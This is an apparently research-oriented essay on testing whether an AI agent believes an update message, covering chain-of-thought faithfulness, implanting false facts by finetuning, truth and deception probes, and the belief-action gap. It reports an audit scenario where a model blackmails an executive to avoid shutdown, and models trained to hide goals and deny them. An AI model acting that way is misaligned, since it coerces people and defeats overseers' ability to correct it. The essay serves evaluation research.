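Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Reading it has an advantage over asking the agent a question, which would draw its attention to credits. Suppose the agent writes, "Credits are now useless," and then collects one. It clearly did not miss the message. But the sentence proves that the agent acted against its belief only if the sentence reflects what produced the action.

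Research on this question has often put hints in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments, including one by Chen and colleagues in 2025, in which models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. An agent that writes nothing about credits may therefore still be acting on a belief about them. The same review cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. It also cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Choosing whether to collect a credit takes little reasoning, so the agent may not need to write any to make that choice. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites more encouraging evidence that three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others, though that comparison used only hints that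 tempt a model to please the user.

Counting mentions can also mislead in the other direction. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint only when comparing it with an answer it has already reached. Similarly, an agent may mention that credits are useless without having considered this when choosing what to do.

Changing the text of the reasoning is a better test. Okcu and colleagues gave their model the grid from one decision and part of the reasoning from another. The model gave an average probability of 60 to 67 percent to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, and 13 to 17 percent to the move it had originally made on that grid. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice changed its preference in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 70 percent, and in 62.5 percent of cases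 where that probability was at least 95 percent. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6 percent of cases.

The text therefore strongly influenced the action, but it was a poor guide to when the model decided. In the 753 decisions where the reasoning explicitly stated the chosen move, the model's preference had almost always settled before that statement, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

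An experimenter can edit the credits agent's reasoning in the same way, changing "credits are now useless" to "credits still save five steps" in some copies and replacing it with a neutral remark in others. If 90 percent of copies collect a credit whichever sentence they contain, the sentence has little effect on the choice. If 40 percent collect one after the original sentence and 95 percent after the edited one, what the agent writes about credits affects what it does, but something else must explain why 40 percent still collect one after the original sentence. The edited sentence might also give the copies a new belief, so the result shows that the agent can use such a sentence, not that it believed the original one.

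The agent may also give a reason for collecting the credit. *Position* (2026) describes a way to check this reason by changing the factor the agent cited as decisive and seeing whether its behaviour changes as the reason implies. For example, if the agent writes that it is collecting a useless credit because its instructions require it to, the experimenter can delete that instruction from a copy of the agent. If the copy still collects the credit, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

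## Testing whether the agent relies on the message in other tasks

An agent that believes credits are useless should leave them out of its plans and time estimates even when nobody mentions them. If the agent is only repeating the update message, it may answer questions about credits correctly but still include them in its plans and estimates.

This gap is clear when researchers train false claims into a model. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description with models trained on 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. Both kinds of training did about equally well when the researchers asked directly about the claim. But the varied documents made models much more likely to rely on the claim in tasks that only touched on the subject.

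### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely a new claim behaves like a model's ordinary knowledge. They test whether the model uses the claim in related tasks (generality), whether it keeps the claim under scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements (internal representation).

They expected some claims to be harder to implant than others, so they used 24 false facts from four classes.

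- After-cutoff facts concern events later than the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025.
- Before-cutoff facts are false versions of recent events that the model may have read about, such as a golfer turning down a new league in 2022.
- Subtle facts are technical claims that sound plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.
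- Egregious facts contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

The researchers gave these facts to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, one at a time and in three ways. The simplest was to state the fact in the system prompt. They had another model write 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best. The second was mechanistic editing, which alters the weights that store an association, such as the one between baking a cake and 350°F. The third was synthetic document finetuning, in which they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

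Three tests measured generality: downstream tasks, questions about causal implications, and Fermi estimates (rough calculations from several guesses). For the false fact that cakes usually bake at 450°F, for example, the model had to write the code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot their ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

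Prompted models and document-trained models both used most of the false facts in these tasks, though they used the egregious ones less. Edited models mostly failed to use the false facts. One false fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When the user asked for help with a failing trading algorithm, the prompted model and the document-trained model both proposed building this invented effect into it.

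### What happens under challenge

The prompted models dropped the false claims when the researchers challenged them. One false claim was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, when they had rejected it. The researchers told the models that their recent training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. The prompted model then answered that the amendment had failed, but the document-trained model repeated that it had passed by 52 to 48 percent.

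Two further challenges gave similar results. In one, the model had to find the error in a passage that stated the false fact. In the other, a second model argued against the fact over four turns. Document-trained models continued to support most of the false facts, apart from some egregious ones, and often defended them. Reasoning before answering also made little difference. When the researchers trained facts into Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, it changed its position during its reasoning in at most about 10 percent of cases.

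Prompting is the method closest to an update message, but these results don't show that agents never really believe what they are told. The claim about Kansas contradicted what the model had learned in training, whereas the update message conflicts only with earlier experience in the task, and a change in the scheduler would explain that conflict.

Slocum and colleagues also found that a system prompt was the weakest way to present evidence in context and a fictional web search the strongest. Search results that contradicted a fact added by training greatly reduced the model's reliance on that fact. However, when a model without this training saw search results supporting a false claim, it shifted about as far toward the claim, even though it had learned otherwise. Models may therefore follow a tool result closely without weighing it against what they have learned.

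A model can also pass the generality tests by pretending to believe what it was told. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a fact was true, it did well on ordinary questions but badly when they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning. It also dropped many of the subtle and before-cutoff facts in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, whereas the document-trained model kept them. An experimenter could run a similar test with credits by telling a copy of the agent that a late finish would lose a customer's records. A copy that had left credits out of its plan only as a pretence would have a reason to put them back, but so would a copy with a slight but sincere doubt about the message, since including credits takes little effort and might prevent a late finish.

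### Do told facts look like known facts inside the model?

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Standard probes, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the false facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false. This happened whether the model had learned the false facts from documents or from a prompt. The main exceptions were egregious false facts.

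They then made the test stricter by training adversarial probes on data that included other implanted facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects with no implanted facts. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on statements about the last. These probes detected most of the false facts, missing only the most plausible ones learned from documents, namely all the after-cutoff facts and three of the five before-cutoff facts.

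A probe that can pick out an implanted fact may be detecting something other than disbelief. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and the adversarial probe seems to have relied partly on features that represent whether something is normal or unusual. The standard probes can mislead in the opposite direction, because they classified prompted facts as true even though the model abandoned many of them under pressure.

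### Training a model to believe its prompt

Document training requires a separate run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that believes whatever is in a marked part of its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in a tag labelled "facts" just before the document. They then put new facts in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

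The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in the model's reasoning. On simple questions about unseen facts, this rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The same generator wrote both the training facts and these test facts. On facts from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

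The trained model did nearly as well as models trained on a single fact at drawing out causal implications and making Fermi estimates. It was weaker when a user twice told it that reliable sources said the opposite. In a set of 80 facts, it still asserted the false fact after both objections in 47 percent of conversations, compared with 0.6 percent for the original model. Models trained on a single fact did so more often.

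Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make the model likely to produce. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken" right after the model read the tag. The original model averaged 0.53 such words for false facts and 0.01 for true ones. The trained model averaged 0.01 for both, so this check gave no sign that it regarded the false facts as false. But training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3. Some of the drop may have occurred because the model became less sensitive to falsehood in general.

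The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate further, and the model held out in 55 percent of the push-back conversations. They warn that the training may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without making it believe the fact more. In an early run, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning, which left it little room to mention the tag. Training agents to pass a test of belief is therefore likely to make that test less informative.

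Sutradhar and Roger hoped that their method would help with alignment audits, in which researchers look for harmful behaviour in staged situations. They used a scenario in which an email assistant learns that an executive will shut it down and that he is having an affair. Without any added statement, a trained version of the larger Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed him in 13 of 120 runs. When told that the situation was real, the model blackmailed him in 8 of 120 runs if the statement was in the tag, 13 if it was elsewhere in the system prompt and 20 if it came from the user. None of these results differed clearly from the runs without the statement. The model rarely said it suspected a test in the first place, so there was little suspicion for the statement to remove.

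They don't claim that the model believes facts of this kind, which concern its own situation, because it might act on them just to go along with what it was told. An update message about credits also concerns the agent's own situation, so a high belief rate for facts about films or geology is weak evidence that the agent will believe the message.

### Citing the message is not a failure

Sutradhar and Roger's scoring doesn't suit a persistence test because it counts any mention of the prompt as a failure. They wanted the model to treat a fact in the prompt as something it had always known. Slocum and colleagues' judge checked only whether the answer agreed with the fact. Counting mentions as failures has a large effect on the score. In one comparison, the original Qwen3-8B acted on 30 percent of the tagged facts but did so without citing the prompt only 8 percent of the time. After training,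 Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90 percent of them, yet its belief rate never rose above 0.2.

The credits agent can learn of the change only from the update message. If it writes "I'll skip credits, since the notice at step 30 said they no longer work", it is citing its evidence. An agent that claimed to have always known that credits were useless would be more worrying. Sutradhar and Roger's results fit this view, because their trained models cited the prompt most for facts from after their training cutoff, which they could not have learned anywhere else.

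Citing the message counts as relying on it only if the agent also endorses it. An agent that writes "the notice says credits don't work, so I'll start the jobs" is relying on the message, but one that writes "the notice says credits don't work, but they have saved five steps every time" is not. A scorer should record separately whether the agent cites the message, whether it expresses doubt, and whether its plan makes sense if the message is true.

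### Training the belief in

Instead of sending a message, an experimenter could train the agent to believe that credits stop working. An agent that believed from the start that credits were useless would never collect any, so the experimenter could train it on documents in which credits save time under version 1 of the scheduler and have no effect under version 2. At step 30, the job output would show that the scheduler now runs version 2.

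A second copy of the model would train on similar documents about a feature unrelated to credits, and would receive the ordinary update message at step 30. If only the copy with the trained belief stops, the second copy probably did not believe the message. If both continue, doubt about the sender becomes a less likely explanation, provided that other tests confirm the trained belief.

However, training can change more than one belief. In the blackmail scenario, the untrained Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed the executive in 121 of 240 runs, compared with 33 of 240 after Sutradhar and Roger trained it on false facts about subjects such as films and history. Models trained on a single fact also became more likely to believe that invented things, such as a mineral called "orrenite", were real. The average probability they gave rose from 1 percent to 34 percent. Slocum and colleagues found that document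 training can make a model bring up its new fact in conversations where it is barely relevant. An agent trained on thousands of documents about credits might think about credits more often, and perhaps collect more of them, for that reason alone.

Training a belief into a model is therefore more useful for checking the tests than for replacing the message. A model trained to believe that credits are useless should pass tests of belief, and a model only told to pretend should fail at least the tests that apply pressure. If the tests don't distinguish these two models, they won't be much use on an agent whose belief is unknown.

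### Five tasks for the credits agent

After the update message, the experimenter forks the run into several copies and gives each copy one new task. Most of the tasks concern a second agent that has five jobs to run on the same scheduler and whose only goal is to finish them quickly. As in the earlier example, each job took 12 steps without a credit and 7 with one before the update. If the message is true, each job now takes 7 steps either way.

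| Task for the copy | If it believes the message | If it thinks credits still work |
|---|---|---|
| Write a plan for the second agent | Run the jobs at once | Collect a credit before each job |
| Estimate how long the five jobs take if the second agent does nothing else | 35 steps | 60 steps |
| Choose between running the jobs at once and first spending ten steps on five credits | Run them at once (35 steps against 45) | Collect the credits (45 steps against 60) |
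| Explain why a job without a credit took 12 steps, when its log also shows a five-step network fault | The network fault | The missing credit |
| Answer a user who says that credits have always saved five steps | They did until step 30, and the plan stands | The user is right, and the plan should include credits |

The plan and the estimate are the most informative tasks, because neither request mentions credits. The estimate also shows partial belief, since a copy that gives credits a 40 percent chance of still working should expect 35 + 0.4 × 25 = 45 steps. When choosing between two plans, a copy should run the jobs at once if it thinks that chance is below 40 percent. The experimenter can move this threshold by changing the price of the credits.

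Having the agent plan for a second agent reduces the influence of its own values. An agent that wants credits for itself gains nothing if the second agent collects them. But it might want credits collected no matter who collects them, or it might recommend them from habit. If a copy estimates that the jobs will take 35 steps without credits but still tells the second agent to collect credits, its advice doesn't come from a belief that credits save time.

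A copy that only repeats the message will probably do well when the user objects, since it can quote the message in reply, but it may still estimate 60 steps. The objection should contain no new evidence, because a sensible agent would change its mind if the user reported a new test in which credits worked. Some copies should face the opposite objection, that credits are obviously useless now. A copy that agrees with both users is deferring to them, so its answers are weak evidence of what it believes.

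The experimenter should give the same tasks to copies of the agent that never received the message. Slocum and colleagues' untrained model often gave answers that fitted the false facts about events after its training cutoff because those facts were plausible. Similarly, an agent might leave credits out of a plan even without the message, because it forgot about them or wanted to keep the plan short.

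The results should also include the number of unclear answers. Slocum and colleagues excluded ambiguous answers from their scores, which is reasonable when there are few. But if 60 of 100 copies wrote plans too vague to classify and 36 of the other 40 left credits out, the score would be 90 percent even though only 36 of the 100 copies clearly relied on the message.

### Changing with the message and with nothing else

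An irrelevant notice, such as the earlier one about time zones, is a useful control for these tasks too. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) combines the responses to relevant and irrelevant changes in a single score. The score is the share of correct actions after a change in the fact that should decide the action, minus the share of unnecessary changes of action when only irrelevant details change.

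Suppose 85 percent of copies leave credits out of the second agent's plan after the update message, and 10 percent leave them out after a notice about time zones. The score is the difference, 0.75. An agent that drops credits after any notice scores 0, and so does an agent that never drops them. Plans for the second agent are a better basis for the score than the agent's own collecting, because an agent that believes the message but wants credits would keep collecting them and also score 0.

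In one of Jia's experiments, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-max chose among six actions, and the prompt contained a field that determined the right one. Both models always chose correctly when given only that field, but did so just 3.3 percent of the time when given only the surrounding text. Jia then replaced the field with one from a different event. GPT-5.4-mini followed the replacement in 95.8 percent of cases and Qwen3-max in 53.3 percent. A simple program that checked whether the field belonged to the current event reduced both figures to 3.3 percent.

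The misplaced field suggests a control for the credits example. Some agents could receive a notice, in the same words as the update, that credits have no effect on a scheduler in another building. An agent that understands the notice should keep planning with credits. If it drops them, it is reacting to the phrase "credits have no effect", and it may be doing the same when it responds to the real update.

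Jia makes no claim about what the models believe, and a perfect score wouldn't justify one. The field could contain the code for the correct action, so a model could succeed by copying it. This is another reason to word the update message as a fact about credits rather than an instruction.

### When the tests disagree

A copy may pass some of these tests and fail others. Slocum and colleagues saw this in a model they had trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when they asked it to find the error in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

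The model may not have believed either law and just produced whatever suited the request. Or its belief may have been fragmented, meaning that it had information it used for some purposes and not for others. Similarly, someone whose office has moved may give every visitor the new address and then drive to the old building on Monday morning. She knows about the move, and her mistake doesn't show that she is attached to the old building.

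The credits agent could be in the same position. It might advise the second agent correctly, estimate 35 steps, and then collect another credit for itself. These results would show that it had the information and could use it, but not that the belief influenced its choice to collect the credit.

An experimenter could blame any mismatch between belief and action on fragmentation, so the explanation is only useful if it predicts where the mismatches will occur. If the belief is fragmented, the agent's success should depend on the kind of task. It might do well when writing a plan in prose and badly when choosing its next command during a run, whoever receives the credits. If the agent wants credits, its choices should depend more on who receives them.

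The experimenter can test these predictions by asking a copy to run one job for the second agent and then its own next job, with the same tools and list of available commands. Each agent would keep any credits collected for its jobs. If the copy also collects a useless credit for the second agent, it probably isn't using the message when it chooses commands, although it may value credits no matter who gets them. If it skips the second agent's credit and then collects one for itself, a difference between planning and acting can't explain the choice. That makes intrinsic value more likely, but the experimenter should repeat the test with the jobs in the opposite order and check that the agent's instructions don't tell it to collect credits for itself.

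## Reading the belief from the model's activations

The credits agent might plan correctly for another agent and still collect a useless credit for itself, and its output may not reveal what it believed when it made that choice. An experimenter can look for the belief at that moment, without asking the agent anything, in the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. If activations differ systematically between agents that expect credits to help and agents that don't, the experimenter can train a classifier, called a probe, on the difference and apply it to an agent whose belief is in doubt.

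### How to build a probe

The experimenter collects activations from many cases with known answers, always at the same layer and the same point in the text, and labels each case 1 or 0. The usual classifier is a logistic regression, which gives the probability of label 1 as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w · x + b.

x is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. We get z by multiplying each activation by its weight, summing the results and adding the constant b. We fit the probe by choosing the w and b that make the correct labels as probable as possible.

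Suppose the model had only two activations per token, and fitting gave weights w = (2, 1) and bias b = −0.5. For activations x = (1.5, −0.5), z is 2 and the probability is 0.88. If the first activation fell to −0.5, z would be −2 and the probability 0.12. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which is why researchers speak of a "truth direction" or "belief direction".

Real probes have far more inputs. Okcu and colleagues used 8,640, taking 2,880 numbers from each of three tokens. With so many weights, a probe can fit accidental features of its training cases, so researchers penalise large weights and test the probe on cases they held back. Okcu and colleagues also kept every grid state from appearing in both the training and test sets, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising states it had already seen.

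Held-out cases are still an easy test if they resemble the training cases, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained probes to detect deception by giving a model the same factual statements under two system prompts, one describing it as honest and the other as deceptive. They scored each probe by AUC, which is how often it ranked a deceptive reply above an honest one. Guessing scores 50 percent. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 99 percent on nine of ten datasets. The standard probe, trained only on simple facts, averaged 69 percent across the same ten and scored 37 percent on one.

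Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of the two prompts explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5 percent. Anyone building a probe for credits should therefore be most careful about what distinguishes the cases labelled 1 from those labelled 0.

### A probe for "a credit would still help"

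The experimenter needs training cases that leave little doubt about what the agent believes, which rules out runs with the update message. They could instead use matched pairs of runs in which the agent learns from the job times how many steps credits save. The runs in each pair are identical except that credits save five steps in one and none in the other.

1. Run each pair until the agent has seen many jobs with and without credits.
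2. Ask forked copies to estimate the next job's length, and keep only pairs in which both agents evidently learned how credits work.
3. Record the original agents' activations just before they start to reason about the next step.
4. Label the run 1 if credits help and 0 if they don't.
5. Fit the probe on most of the pairs and test it on the rest.

A probe trained this way could succeed without detecting the belief. If jobs without a credit always took 12 steps when credits helped and 7 when they didn't, the probe could just detect the number 12. The experimenter should therefore vary the length of the jobs.

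A harder problem is that the probe might detect an intention to collect credits instead of the belief that credits save steps, because the agent will collect them in nearly all the runs labelled 1 and skip them in nearly all the others. The probe would then classify an agent that keeps collecting after the update as still holding the belief, whether or not it does. To prevent this, some pairs should require six steps to collect a credit, so that the agent skips credits even when they save five. In other pairs, the user should order the agent to collect a credit before every job, so that it collects them even when they are useless.

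The probe must also work when the agent learns about credits from text. Some training runs could start with a description of the scheduler that says, in various ways, that credits do or don't save time. The experimenter then tests the probe on wordings absent from training. If training used "credits have no effect", a test could use "a job takes just as long whether or not you collect a credit first". Other test runs should contain the familiar phrase without its usual meaning, such as "an earlier report that credits have no effect was wrong". A probe that gives a low probability here is detecting the phrase.

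The experimenter should apply the probe to step 31 of a run with the update message only after these tests. An output of 0.12 means that the activations resemble those from runs where credits were useless. It is still not a credence, so the experimenter can't compare it with the break-even credence of 20 percent without calibrating the probe, for example on agents whose credits work one time in five.

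### Truth probes and their critics

Most research on reading beliefs from activations has looked for a general representation of truth. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced a method that needs no labels, which Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) describe in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. It takes pairs of opposite statements and looks for a direction along which their probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to 1. For each pair, the training penalty is

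(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The second term discourages a probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. But 0.1 and 0.9 score equally well, so the method finds a direction without showing which end means "true".

Marks and Tegmark (2023) took simple, uncontroversial statements labelled true or false and computed the direction from the average activations for the false statements to the average for the true ones. When they moved a false statement's activations along this direction, the model became more likely to call the statement true.

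Properties other than truth could produce such results, because true statements are often also widely believed or easy to look up. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recall testing an earlier probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even though they had trained the probe on some negations.

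They propose four criteria for calling a representation a belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The probe should give mostly true answers on matters where we expect the model to be right. For credits, this means runs in which the agent has watched many jobs finish.
- **Coherence.** Rephrasing a claim shouldn't change the result, and negating it should reverse the result. If the agent reads "a credit would shorten the next job" and then "the next job would take just as long without a credit", the probe should score the two statements in opposite ways.
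- **Uniformity.** The same probe should work across subjects. A probe trained only on credits might detect something peculiar to them, so the experimenter should try it on other subgoals, such as reserving memory or caching files.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation in deciding what to output.

Requiring accuracy is a problem for a persistence test because the agent's belief may well be false. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a belief be reasonable given the model's evidence, but rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test. They suggest starting with cases where the model should be right, and looking for false beliefs once the method works.

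### How context changes what a probe detects

Schouten and colleagues tested whether a probe's output for a sentence depends on the sentences before it. For example, a prompt might state that a picture shows four children playing in water and then that the children are wet. The first sentence should make the second more probable. The probes generally responded to such information, but they often responded to unrelated sentences too.

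Schouten and colleagues also distinguish two ways a model could use the first sentence. It could take the sentence as true because the text asserts it, or it could judge for itself whether the sentence is true. The same distinction applies to an update message. If the credits probe drops after the message, the agent may have accepted the message, or the model may represent any assertion as true while it works out what follows from it. The implausible message that credits now save 500 steps helps tell these apart, because a probe for "a credit saves more than 100 steps" should stay low after that message if the agent judges what it reads.

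Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that context can reverse a probe's output. They looked for a "factuality" direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions with both possible answers. After they told the model that it was opposite day and gave two examples of reversed answers, the false answers scored as more factual than the true ones. The direction had apparently tracked which answer the model was supposed to give.

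To fix this, they trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day examples, and it remained mostly stable for general science questions. They then put a conversation into the model's context in which an AI gradually claimed to have spiritual powers and finally to be a god. On questions about those claims, the probe then scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The same happened with questions about the model's consciousness after a conversation on that subject. Gemma had not written either conversation. The effect was much weaker when the context contained a science-fiction story instead.

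When the context was a debate between two AIs, one of which claimed to be conscious, the verdict switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits a model playing a role better than one changing its beliefs. They tested few conversations, most of them odd, but a long run in which an agent repeatedly collects credits might also lead it to play a role.

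A probe trained on activations from step 5 may therefore not be reliable at step 31. The training runs should be as long as the test runs, and the experimenter should check the probe at step 31 on claims about the same task that have not changed, such as the number of jobs left. If the probe gets those wrong, its output on credits is weak evidence of what the model believes about them.

### Saying it without representing it

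An agent that writes "credits are useless now" may only be going along with the message. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied a more obvious case of this by having Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical figures, including Darwin. They collected false statements that each figure would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. For comparison, they used equally false statements on similar topics that the figure would have rejected.

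They created the simplest personas with a system prompt or a list of biographical facts in the context. For others, they trained the model on 300 answers written in character. They also used a more thorough method called character training, in which they taught the model the persona's voice and worldview and then trained it on self-descriptions. They compared these personas with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations.

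The researchers trained the truth probe, a logistic regression, on 800 true and 800 false statements. They scaled its output so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also adapted two of Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth, in which they challenged the model after it had asserted a false claim and asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim.

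| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Claims defended when challenged | Answers that relied on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The light methods changed what the model said but barely changed the probe's output. With a system prompt, the model identified itself as the persona in every test. After training on 300 answers, it often stayed in character when challenged but took back its claim to be the persona. Emergent misalignment changed both the probe's output and the model's behaviour. Character training changed behaviour about as much but changed the probe's output less.

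The comparison isn't exact because the claims differed. The probe result for emergent misalignment comes from statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities. On some other subjects, the misaligned models' behaviour changed while the probe's score hardly did. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may track how plausible a statement sounds. But its score did predict behaviour to some extent. The persona models defended about 7 percent of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27 percent of claims that scored one standard deviation above.

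These results suggest a way to recognise an agent that claims to accept the update without believing it. The agent would say that credits are useless, but the probe would still give a high probability that they help. If the agent kept collecting credits, doubt about the message would explain its behaviour better than the idea that it values credits for their own sake.

However, an update message states a fact rather than assigning the agent a role. A model can play Darwin without accepting that the aether exists, but when Slocum and colleagues argued in a prompt that a false claim was true, standard probes mostly classified the claim as true.

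A claim about the current task may also behave differently from a claim about the world. Llama learned about the aether in training, and a prompt doesn't change the weights that store that knowledge. The update message only has to override thirty steps of experience, so the representation of credits should be easier to change than that of the aether. In Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, representations of the questions under discussion did flip, while those of general facts mostly stayed the same.

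The same probe result therefore means different things for the two kinds of claim. If the probe's reading for credits doesn't change after the update, that is a stronger sign of a missed or rejected message than it would be for the aether. But a change is weaker evidence of belief for credits, since a change of role or a mere assertion might produce it.

### The same denial, true and false

A probe that only detects the message should fail when the text is the same in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. In one comparison, two models denied having a particular goal. One had that goal and the other had a different one, so only the first model's denial was false. With the reasoning removed, the two models' transcripts had the same structure, but the probe distinguished them with an AUC of 99.5 percent.

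The two models had different weights, so a probe might tell them apart for reasons unrelated to belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also tested whether the probe could distinguish a model's denials of its own goal from the same model's denials of goals it didn't have. The AUC was above 90 percent for five of the eight models and 63 percent for the worst. They present evidence that the worst-scoring model may not have believed it had the goal in that context. A model's tendency to answer yes or no when asked whether it had been truthful was about as informative as the probe, with a median AUC of 91 percent for both.

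An experimenter could test the credits probe in a similar way, using the copy trained to believe that credits stop working under version 2 of the scheduler. They would train a second copy on documents in which credits keep working, then give both copies the same log announcing version 2. For the first copy, the probe should give a low probability that credits still work, and for the second, a high one. Its outputs about unrelated parts of the task should be the same for both.

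### The belief-action gap

Even a good probe shows only that the agent has some information, and the agent may choose without using it. Okcu and colleagues measured how far an agent's actions depart from the beliefs in its activations, using the idea of regret. The regret of an action in a given state is the value of the best available action minus the value of the one taken. If the agent is unsure of the state, we can average the regret over the possible states, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each is. Okcu and colleagues split this expected regret into two parts:

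expected regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect information.

The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best single action minus that of the action the agent took, both calculated from the agent's beliefs. The value of perfect information is how much more the agent could expect to gain if it learned the true state before choosing.

In the credits example, collecting a credit is worth 4 steps if credits help and −1 if they don't, and skipping is worth 0. Suppose the probe shows a 10 percent credence that credits help, and the agent collects one. Collecting has an expected value of 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5, so the gap between skipping and collecting is 0.5. If the agent could first learn whether credits help, it would collect only when they do and expect to gain 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 steps. The best it can do without knowing is 0, so perfect information is worth 0.4. Expected regret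 is the sum, 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

| Credence that credits help | Choice | Belief-action gap | Value of perfect information | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Collect | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 10% | Skip | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 30% | Collect | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The two agents that collect have similar expected regret, but only the first acts against its belief. The second makes the best choice it can with the information it has.

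The gap depends on what we assume the agent values. If the first agent valued a credit for its own sake, as much as one step of job time, collecting would be worth 0.5 to it and the gap would be zero. So a gap calculated from job time alone shows that something besides the agent's belief and its wish to finish is affecting its choice, but doesn't identify what that is.

Okcu and colleagues studied 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B in a grid with a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate where the agent thought it was, whether it thought it had the key, and whether it thought the door was open. They inferred its values from its choices. They then compared the action it chose when forced to answer immediately with the action it chose after reasoning. Reasoning reduced the average gap in expected value between the agent's action and the best action given its beliefs from 0.467 to 0.268.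 But the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so expected regret, which is the sum of the two, fell only from 0.681 to 0.582.

The agent's actions became more consistent with the decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs became less precise. On grid states the probe hadn't seen, it identified the agent's exact position 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent after. It also became less accurate about the key and the door.

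The probe's loss of precision may account for some of the fall in the gap. If the decoded credence in the credits example rose from 0 to 20 percent only because the probe had become less certain, the gap for collecting a credit would fall from 1 to 0 with no change in the agent's behaviour. Some of the measured gap may also be error in the estimated values, which predicted only 45.2 percent of the agent's actions after reasoning and 29.2 percent before, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four moves.

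Other evidence from the study doesn't rely on these estimates, including the three times the agent walked into a wall that the model could correctly report. Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about walls, the key and the door throughout its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any answer switching between right and wrong. In 161 of the changes, the model switched from a good move to a bad one, and in 66 of these all six of its answers were still correct.

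In a comparison on 15 grid states, asking the model which neighbouring cells were walls was more accurate than probing its activations, though a question can also prompt the model to work out the answer. The model's answers were always right, while the probes were right 73 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the direction. A probe that fails to find a belief about credits is therefore weak evidence that the agent has none.

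### Changing the representation

An experimenter can test whether the agent uses a representation by changing it and seeing what else changes. They might add a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations (steering) or replace the activations with those from another run (patching).

Schouten and colleagues shifted the model's representation of the first sentence in each pair along the direction that separates "true" from "false". This affected where the second sentence fell along the same direction, which suggests that the model uses the direction when it draws inferences. However, they measured the effect with a probe, so the result does not show that the direction governs what a model does.

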